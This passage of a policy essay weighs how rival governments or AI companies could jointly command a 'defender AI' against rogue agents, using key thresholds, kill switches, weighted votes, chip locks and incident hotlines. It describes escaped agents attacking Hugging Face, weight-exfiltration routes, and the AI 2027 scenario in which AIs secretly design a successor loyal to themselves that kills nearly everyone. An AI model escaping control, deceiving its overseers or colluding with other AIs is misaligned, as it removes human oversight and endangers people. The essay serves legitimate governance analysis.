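Requiring approval from three of five keyholders makes both misuse and paralysis less likely than requiring it from two of two, which explains the appeal of adding neutral keyholders. But this advantage depends on the keyholders being independent. Suppose three of the five always vote together because two of them rely on the third for their defence. Whoever captures the leader then has three signatures, so the chance of misuse is at least 5 per cent, more than 40 times the three-of-five figure in the table. The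 chance of paralysis is at least 10 per cent, since nothing can be approved when the leader is unavailable. In effect the leader decides alone, and the two keyholders outside the bloc cannot veto anything.

Beijing would judge any list of five keyholders with this in mind, as Moscow judged the voting members of the United Nations commission in 1946. Neutral keyholders would be hard to find, because most countries with the skill to judge a defender's requests depend on one of the two powers for chips, trade or protection. Keyholders may also share a technical weakness. If all five store their keys on the same kind of device, a rogue AI that learns to break into one can break into all five.

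The two rivals could insist that both of them sign every time, whatever the others do. That restores the veto and brings back the 19 per cent chance of paralysis, but part of that risk is a staffing problem. If each rival appointed a deputy who could sign when the first official was absent, each side would fail to answer only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one side failed would drop to about 2 per cent. But an intruder could then capture either of two people on each side, so the chance of misuse would rise from 0.25 per cent to about 0.95 per cent. Deputies would not help when a member is available but refuses to sign, which is likely if the rogue AI came from its own laboratory.

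The risk of misuse also grows over time. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims can change with its personnel, and that having great power may itself change them. Suppose each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of capture every year and, once captured, stays captured. After ten years, the chance that any given keyholder has been captured is about 40 per cent. The probability that misuse is possible is then 16 per cent if two of two keys are needed and 32 per cent if three of five are, so the ranking has reversed. Members would need to change the keys and keyholders regularly, and to have some way of removing a keyholder that the rest no longer trusted, though a bloc could abuse that power.

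### Who can switch it off?

The members would need a separate rule for shutting the defender down. MacAskill would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to guard against an American takeover. If any one of the nine could use the switch alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of capture, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the wrong people could shut the defender down. Requiring two founders to act together would cut that chance to 7 per cent, but a member that feared an attack would then have to find a partner in time.

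In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that stops it unless three major international bodies all sign once a week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so nobody could approve one country's machines and shut off another's. Buterin wants this as a way to slow AI down in an emergency, and would turn to it only if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak.

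The all-or-nothing signature addresses a rival's fear because the bodies that hold the switch cannot use it to favour anybody. But it suits pausing AI better than running a defender. If each signer has a 10 per cent chance of missing a given week, the figure used earlier, at least one of the three would miss it 27 per cent of the time, and the world's AI would stop. Careful staffing could greatly reduce that risk, but an attacker could still disable the defender by silencing just one signer. Rogue AI on the same kind of chips would stop too, so the worst case is an attacker with other hardware.

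Petrie and colleagues describe a related, more flexible design, in which chips block themselves unless they install an update every few months, and a group of states must sign any change to the rules. This could give states real joint control of upgrades, since the defender would run only in a version that every required state had signed. Signing software with several keys is already ordinary practice, but the design also needs sealed chips, which nobody had perfected by 2026.

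### Weighted votes and the Intelsat precedent

The calculations so far assume one signature per keyholder, but a country that supplied most of the chips and money would probably demand more. International bodies have often given larger contributors more votes. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the earliest bodies decided by unanimity, commodity organisations adopted weighted voting after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank started with it after the Second.

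The satellite consortium Intelsat, MacAskill's model, shows how a dominant member can accept limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. But for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so Europe alone could only delay them.

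This worked well enough among allies. Most decisions were unanimous, the system covered the globe by 1969, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The armed forces also had separate satellites for their secret traffic. A veto that expires after 60 days is reasonable for a dispute over a launch contract, but a member facing a decision to disable its military AI would care only that the veto expires.

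Forethought's plan for AGI gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent together and all countries in good standing 10 per cent, with 23 per cent for sale. Ordinary business needs only a simple majority, so the United States would decide it alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and all eight other founders would together hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds of votes required.

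This protection could fail because companies may buy the equity on sale, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the rules counted only voting shares, the American portion would be 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is more than two-thirds. The other founders' consent would then be the only check, and the plain-English treaty at the end of the plan omits that condition, mentioning only the two-thirds vote. The plan is an early sketch whose author expects many specifics to be wrong, and a lawyer could fix this one in a sentence. But the gap shows how easily a voting rule can fail to provide the veto it appears to offer.

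China could join this project only as an ordinary member, with no part of the key and no kill switch. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, it would need about ten more percentage points from other countries to block a major decision. MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder. His weighted votes are a way to reassure allies, but a rival that feared the defender would still want a veto of its own.

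The line between major and ordinary decisions would matter too. Forethought explains that the plan gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions and leaves daily operations to the United States. Deploying a defender would be a major decision, but each shutdown it carried out afterwards would look like a daily operation, even though a rival would fear the shutdowns most.

### Consent at the speed of an attack

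Even a fair rule takes time to apply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged nearly 300 recorded actions an hour while inside its systems, so they could have taken almost 600 more during a two-hour conference call between Washington and Beijing. Two hours would be fast, since each official would have to wake someone senior, explain the evidence and consider whether the other side had faked it.

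Members could instead approve certain actions in advance. Keyholders would sign a standing order that let the defender act under specified conditions, and would meet afterwards to review its actions. Patell and Guest discuss a military version called the active shield, a term from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 work for defences designed so that they cannot be used to attack. They list demanding requirements: rivals would have to be confident that the restriction was real and that the owner had no unrestricted replacement, and the system would have to be one that neither side could fool about whether an attack was under way.

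The last requirement is particularly hard for a defender AI to meet. A member could release an agent inside a rival's network, let it behave like a runaway, and wait for the shared defender to shut down the rival's machines. An attacker could also disguise a real runaway as routine maintenance. Petrie and colleagues concede that their sealed chips could not settle such cases, because a chip used to search for software flaws cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

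Patell and Guest think that narrower restrictions would be easier to agree on and harder to fool. A rule against striking first requires a weapon to determine who started a war, whereas a geofence, which stops it from working outside a set area, requires it only to detect its location. A standing order for a defender could be similarly narrow. It might let the defender disconnect a machine in a civilian data centre that a member had listed beforehand, without erasing anything, but require it to reconnect the machine after six hours unless the keyholders confirmed the disconnection. It could also limit how many machines the defender may disconnect in a day.

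Such limits would reduce the harm from a mistake or a trick. In the first section's example, a rival that stood to lose 100 built a counter-system costing 5 once it thought misuse more than 5 per cent likely. If a standing order capped its loss at 20, it would build one only if it thought misuse more than 25 per cent likely. The cap would have to hold even if another member wanted to break it, so the members would still need secure chips or foreign inspectors in the building.

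Narrow standing orders may not reach the source of an attack. In the July attack, a defender with a standing order for Hugging Face's servers alone could have removed the agents there, only for them to return. It would also have needed an order covering the laboratory where they were running, and governments are least likely to include their most advanced laboratories in such orders. Advance approval is probably enough for disconnecting infected civilian machines, which companies already let security software do on their own networks. Entering a foreign system to find the source would still need signatures at the time.

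### Breakout by copying

Members would have to worry about breakout for as long as the defender exists. Unlike seizing an atomic plant, copying the weights gives the other members no warning, and the copy can run as soon as it reaches suitable chips.

The main physical obstacle to stealing the AI is its size. A defender with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. A thief could send that out in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the members limited the building's outgoing link to one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, and a steady stream would be easy to notice. The defender could still send short warnings and commands over the slow link. These numbers are illustrative. A slow link also does nothing against an official who walks out with a storage device, so the building needs guards whom the host government cannot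 simply dismiss.

Limits on training would not prevent this sort of breakout. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². But a government with a stolen defender would not need to train anything. It would need only chips to run the defender, and these are easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

A thief might therefore go undetected until it used the copy. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, thought that it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading in a multilateral project, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject one. The objection is serious for a defender AI, since every member that can inspect the system closely enough to trust it has people who might copy it.

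Petrie and colleagues have a simple model of when states would stick to an agreement on AI. They find it likely to hold if others can detect a defection quickly enough to keep the defector's chance of winning at or below 75 per cent, if everyone sees at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe without coordination, and if winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance. A rough reconstruction shows how the figures fit together. Score the balance as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Defecting is then worth

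0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is about the same as staying. If secret copying delayed detection and raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, defecting would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would unravel. Their model covers AI development in general, but it suggests that a shared defender needs fast detection more than it needs severe punishment.

Members could also reduce what a thief would gain. Frequent updates would make a stolen copy out of date, and the remaining members could routinely train the defender against its older versions. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its word. This is a better guarantee than a large contribution to the project's budget, because a state that planned to break out would gladly pay to be trusted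 until it was ready, but it would lose the chips only if it cheated.

Rivals could also agree to automatic penalties, which Patell and Guest compare to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Under that deal, United Nations sanctions would return once the process was triggered unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments triggered the process in 2025, and the sanctions returned. An automatic lock on a member's data centres would work much faster, but it would be a disaster if someone set it off with forged evidence.

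### What could go wrong if it worked?

Even if the members solved all this and ran a defender that none of them could misuse, they would all depend on one system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That failure was accidental, and many organisations had chosen not to buy the product. A shared defender would have similar access to the networks of rival great powers, and a rogue AI that learned to defeat it in one country could defeat it in all of them.

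The keyholders would also have something close to a monopoly of force, because if armies come to rely on AI, a system that can disable any AI can disable any army. Threshold rules protect keyholders from one another, but two keyholders could still agree to use the system against another country. The 0.25 per cent in the table does not include that possibility, only the chance that two captured governments misuse the system. India or Brazil, for example, would hold no key and could not block the decision. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling chips has significant potential for abuse, and propose that several major states approve every rule. That would give some protection to a country in a dispute with one great power, but little to a country in a dispute with all of them.

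The defender itself might take over. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the United States and China race to build superintelligent systems, then avoid war by signing a treaty that their AIs negotiated. Under the treaty, the AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all humanity. Experts from both countries check that it is built to the agreed design, and officials watch as workers melt down the old chips. But neither of the original AIs is loyal to its own country, and they have designed the successor to serve the two of them. It eventually kills nearly everyone.

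This is fiction, and it assumes that both governments have already lost control of AIs far more able than themselves, but it shows a gap in the safeguards. Each government guards against cheating by the other, and the inspections succeed, yet nobody can catch an aim that the two machines share. Real proposals also depend on AI, though to a lesser degree. Petrie and colleagues propose having AI systems write the software for verifying AI agreements, and giving at least as much computing power to other AI systems that look for faults in it. That helps only if the reviewing systems do not share the faults of the systems that wrote the software.

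Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should stop advancing towards superintelligence instead of pursuing it together, because nobody knows how to make such a system safe and an international body would know no better. A defender could be much less capable than a superintelligence, but their limits would still constrain it. They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times the computing power at which their prohibition would start. MacAskill's treaty allows a thousand times more than they do before anyone needs permission. A defender trained under the stricter limit would be safer to share, but might be too weak to catch agents that had escaped from a secret project.

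Bengio prefers several comparable laboratories to one because the others could respond if one lost control of its system. A joint defender that went wrong would face no comparable rival, especially if its members had destroyed their own systems as a gesture of trust, as the governments do in *AI 2027*.

His argument against a single system is strong, but it leaves open how different the several systems would be. His laboratories would share their research, so they might also share their mistakes. Two rivals might produce more useful differences if each built a defender with its own data and staff, and the shared body could act only when both systems flagged the same program. If each system wrongly flagged one lawful program in a thousand and missed one hostile program in ten, and their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly flag only one lawful program in a million but miss 19 per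 cent of the hostile ones. The members would face the same trade-off as in choosing between two signatures and one, and each would own a complete defender that it could use without asking the other.

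## Could competing companies share a defender?

Competing companies could set up a shared defender AI without waiting for a treaty. Several of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 had escaped from companies' own tests. American AI companies already help one another against hostile AI in a few ways, but none of these arrangements lets one company block what another does with its AI.

### What AI companies already share

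The main channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry set up in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to exchange three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous new abilities, including the ability to act autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

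Each member decides what to tell the others. Such sharing would have helped little in the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI took about a week to find out that the agents were its own. Nobody is obliged to act on a warning, either. The Frontier Model Forum treats the response to an incident as a separate matter for the company's internal teams and the affected parties.

Companies also give outsiders access to their strongest models for finding software flaws. Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, among the first partners. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries,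 provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic chooses the partners, sets the price and decides when to change the model. Google and Microsoft could stop selling access to the model through their cloud services, but Anthropic could keep selling it through its own.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme works through security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved partners can use the models to protect their customers but can't pass the models on to them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the security company Abnormal uses the models to detect and contain rogue AI in the cloud, which is close to a small defender AI. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has said it isn't practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI reviews every applicant to the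 partner programme and guarantees none of them a place.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic has also admitted six researchers from METR, which helped investigate the July attack. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block their findings and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are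 built.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

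METR now works with both companies and is the industry's closest equivalent to a shared inspector. But each company learns only what METR can publish about the other, and METR, whose role is to assess models, has no power to stop a company from running one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is looser still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC found that it was still undecided who would pay the auditors and how much access they would have.

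| Arrangement | Who decides | What a competitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Each member, about its own information | Receive warnings if it is a member |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Use the model if Anthropic admits it |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Apply to become a partner |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, by contract with the evaluators | Read the published reports |
| White House accord | Each company, about its own auditor | Read whatever the auditor publishes |

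### How competitors blocked the Conficker worm

Competitors worked together much more closely in 2009 against Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself). It began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft had released a patch that would have kept it out. Every day the infected machines calculated a new list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions, so the worm's author could command millions of computers by registering one of those addresses.

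Researchers worked out the formula, so they could generate each day's list in advance and register the addresses first. The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft and others, had tried this against an earlier network of infected machines called Srizbi, but ran short of money after about two weeks. The Conficker Working Group spread the work among more organisations, including Microsoft, rival antivirus companies such as Symantec and McAfee, and VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias, which ran address endings such as .com, .biz and .info. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees.

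The group also pooled data. It directed the infected machines to its own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded where the connections came from. The members stored the records at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which they regarded as neutral, and some companies restricted how others could use their data.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group made decisions by consensus and had no formal hierarchy, so no company felt that a rival was overruling it, but nobody could give orders. One member called it "a coalition of the willing" whose volunteers would have quit if anyone had tried to force them. In mid-March the group split into specialised teams, partly because it was growing so fast. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many for major decisions,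 and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

A new version of the worm was due to start generating 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April, spread over 116 address endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to contact all of them. The vast majority cooperated, and the group blocked the addresses on 1 April.

Nearly everyone interviewed for the review thought the group had succeeded in keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. But members had missed two addresses in March through human error, and nearly a million machines moved to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and on 8 April the author used this to install spam software and a fake security program. The review relies on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on the draft. According to the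 review, the author did not seem to be trying very hard, so it's difficult to say whether the group prevented a serious attack.

### Why nobody finished cleaning up

At least five million machines were still infected when the Rendon Group wrote its review, and members of the working group called the clean-up their biggest failure. The companies that ran the address endings could block addresses because they controlled the registers. To clean the machines, the working group would have had to persuade millions of owners to act or enter the machines itself. It had concentrated on blocking, and its contacts with internet providers were haphazard. Providers might pay to clean up their own customers' machines, but nobody had a commercial reason to clean up the internet as a whole. People with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch. Rodney Joffe of Neustar complained that a law against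 running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had stopped researchers from releasing a cure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group took over the addresses. National clean-up campaigns in countries such as Germany and Australia had made no visible difference. Factors such as the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries, according to a passage quoted by The Register (2015). The paper also suggested that some internet providers may not have thought a neutralised worm worth the trouble. Blocking had made cleaning seem less urgent, although some of the machines also carried other infections.

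A rogue AI is unlikely to take instructions from a predictable list of addresses, but it needs computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the world's supply, and they could agree to cut off escaped agents on their own machines, much as the registries blocked addresses on their own registers. No company would need a say over another's defender. The agreement would not cover agents on private servers or in a developer's own test systems, where the July agents were running. Mistakes would also do more harm than they did in 2009, when the group wrongly shut down a few websites and soon restored them. Wrongly cutting off a competitor's commercial agents could halt the work of thousands of customers.

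### Competition law, liability and secrets

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging warnings carries little legal risk. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption, originally for ten years. Companies are still careful. Lawyers for the Frontier Model Forum's members helped define what the Forum could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and in May 2026 the Forum called for clearer legal frameworks and protections (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Some members of the Conficker group worried about competition law even though they were only blocking a worm.

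Joint control would be legally riskier. Suppose six companies share a defender, and any four of them can declare a program rogue. Four of them vote to shut down a fifth company's new agent a week before it goes on sale. Even if they honestly think the agent is dangerous, a court could see competitors combining to keep a product off the market. The companies could give the decision to independent staff who follow published criteria, or ask Congress for a wider antitrust exemption, though Congress would probably want government supervision in return.

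A shared defender could also expose its members to liability. Entering a computer without authorisation is a crime in the United States, and the 2015 law does not protect defensive measures that damage other people's systems without their consent. Members could sign a contract that lets the defender into their networks and sets out who would pay for a wrongful shutdown. If an escaped agent reached the servers of a hospital or foreign company that had not signed, the defender would need the owner's permission or the help of the police.

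Even the members might hesitate to let the defender in, because their networks contain unreleased models and research. Companies can be very protective of such information. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, even a nonprofit with no AI product to sell may have to leave out details of model design. A neutral body like the Conficker group's host could run the defender and tell members only what they needed to know to respond. It would also have to prevent members from exploiting the data, as some in the Conficker group feared that others would use sinkhole records to sell clean-up services.

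One company's lead could make the bargain harder. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, warns that if a leading company automated its AI research, its internal models might pull further and further ahead of those available to everyone else. The strongest model would probably make the best defender, so the other members would depend on the leader, as Glasswing's partners depend on Anthropic. The leader would also have the least reason to give its competitors a veto, even though its own agents would be the hardest to stop if they escaped.

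Companies are more likely to agree to share a defender while their positions are close, since any of them might soon be behind. In late 2026 they were fairly close. By Anthropic's own figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its newest general model, Fable 5.2, leads on most tests, but it is less than five percentage points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one coding test and behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business tasks. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many competitors would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

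### How an American consortium would look from Beijing

A neutral host and a fair voting rule might reassure Google that OpenAI could not use the defender against it. They would do much less to reassure China, because the US government has legal power over every member.

The US government used that power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic thought the government had made a mistake, but it withdrew both models from all its customers to be sure of complying. It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude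 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

Washington did not order Anthropic to attack anyone, but Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that an American company's objections would not protect them for long. Suppose at least four of six companies must sign before the defender acts, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture. The chance that somebody could misuse the defender is then about 0.009 per cent. But if Beijing sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington will one day compel all six to sign, it will put the chance of misuse at 10 per cent or more, and adding more American companies would not lower it.

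Beijing also has reason to think the Forum has taken sides. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who copy their models by training on the models' answers. The blog is a weak source, but the Institute for Progress also wants American competition authorities to help companies counter such copying. The companies have an obvious interest in protecting their products, but China would still be unlikely to let a defender into its networks if it came from a group that was also collecting evidence against Chinese laboratories. A Chinese consortium would similarly worry Washington, because Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work.

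### Bringing in foreign companies

Including foreign companies would extend the defender's reach, because a rogue AI could come from a laboratory in any country with the chips. The Conficker group could not have blocked addresses ending in .cn without the Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government. Members expected difficulties, but the Chinese authorities agreed and blocked all the addresses. The group also included Russia's Kaspersky. Several members thought that a leading role for the US government would have complicated international cooperation.

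A foreign company whose signature is required could also refuse to let Washington use the defender against that company's country. Beijing would trust a Chinese company's veto far more than an American promise not to use the defender against China.

But in 2009 China acted only on its own registry. It kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group. A shared defender would require much more cooperation. A Chinese company could not defy Beijing, just as Anthropic could not defy Washington, so its veto would in practice belong to the Chinese government. The two governments would then share command through their companies without having agreed on what counts as rogue.

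American export controls could also stop Chinese engineers from examining the model the defender was built on, as the June order did for Anthropic's foreign staff. The members could use an openly available model instead, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. But anyone building a rogue AI could then download the same model and practise against it.

Companies from third countries would be easier to include. Glasswing already has partners in more than 15 countries, though they are users with no vote. A French or Japanese company whose signature was required could refuse an American request more easily than an American company could, and it might warn the world if someone misused the defender. This would reassure Beijing somewhat, but only if the company's refusal could stop the system. If the defender ran on American machines under American control, Washington could cut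 off the foreign members as quickly as it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June.

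## Would something less than joint control be enough?

In the autumn of 2026 the American and Chinese governments began new talks on the dangers of AI, but neither proposed sharing a defender AI. They agreed to keep meeting and to warn each other of serious incidents, which leaves each in sole command of its own systems. They could also compare safety methods, and a government that is ahead could limit its own AI without waiting for a treaty. Rivals could take these steps much sooner than they could build a joint data centre, but most of the steps would do little to ease a rival's main fear, which is that the owner of a defender AI will turn it on them.

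### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington soon afterwards, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that the leaders would also call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese accounts such as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

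According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* called for agreement on what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report one, and what should happen if it doesn't. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time had been too short in September.

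Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to a second-hand account of the interview in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If the understanding holds, it might restrict a defender AI too, since entering a foreign military network on its own could count as a major military operation.

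The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether officials met that day, and neither government appeared to have announced a result by early December.

The agreements don't provide for sharing model weights, code or chips, and neither country can inspect the other's laboratories or veto its use of AI. Of the six things that rivals might share, the two governments have agreed to share only warnings and perhaps some information about how they test models. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably object to a jointly commanded defender.

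Both governments are also restricting the technology they would need to share. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Those controls would probably cover a Chinese defender AI.

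### Why the talks stay modest

Liu Chong argues that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without exchanging model parameters or core technology. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Cooperation on these terms would rule out a shared defender that both sides could examine fully, because a model's parameters include its weights. The two sides could still exchange warnings, agree on definitions and describe their safety tests to each other. Liu does not speak for the government, but a researcher at such an institute is unlikely to publicly take a position that the government strongly opposes.

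American analysts have similarly low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. But Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If both are right, Washington will talk about safety as long as the talks don't threaten its lead.

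### What a hotline could do in an attack

The incident channel mainly addresses the fear that an accident will look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into its sensitive infrastructure. Australia says that an agent from the American company OpenAI has already breached a government health data portal, though as an American ally it had little reason to suspect an attack.

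The July agents would have been a hard test for the channel. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have asked on 13 July whether they were American. Washington would have asked OpenAI, which did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July, and OpenAI would have truthfully replied that it knew of nothing. Washington would then have told Beijing that the agents were not American. A week later it would have had to withdraw that denial, and Beijing would have trusted the channel less.

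Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger might be an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Chan expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many more notices, and a rival would learn something about the sender's weaknesses from each one.

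A 1971 Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had more substance than the 2026 agreement. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless, and both promised to keep improving their safeguards against accidents. The 2026 agreement has no known equivalent of the duty to try to remove the danger.

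Even prompt notice can fail to prevent a false alarm. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile and raised an alarm that reached President Yeltsin.

An attacker could also misuse the channel. A government that sent AI agents into a rival's power grid might report that they had escaped from a laboratory, and the rival could not tell from the message alone whether this was true. The report would be more believable if it included details for identifying the agents and the addresses of the machines they were running on, so that the rival could block them. An honest government would lose little by sharing this, while an attacker would be defeating its own attack. The two sides would then be sharing data as well as warnings, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability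 will depend on how they protect sensitive information.

### Each side securing its own AI

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a step beyond warnings that he calls "AI safety in parallel". He studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He wants each government to make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other side does, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Meetings between the two would spread good safety methods and give each side some idea of the other's precautions.

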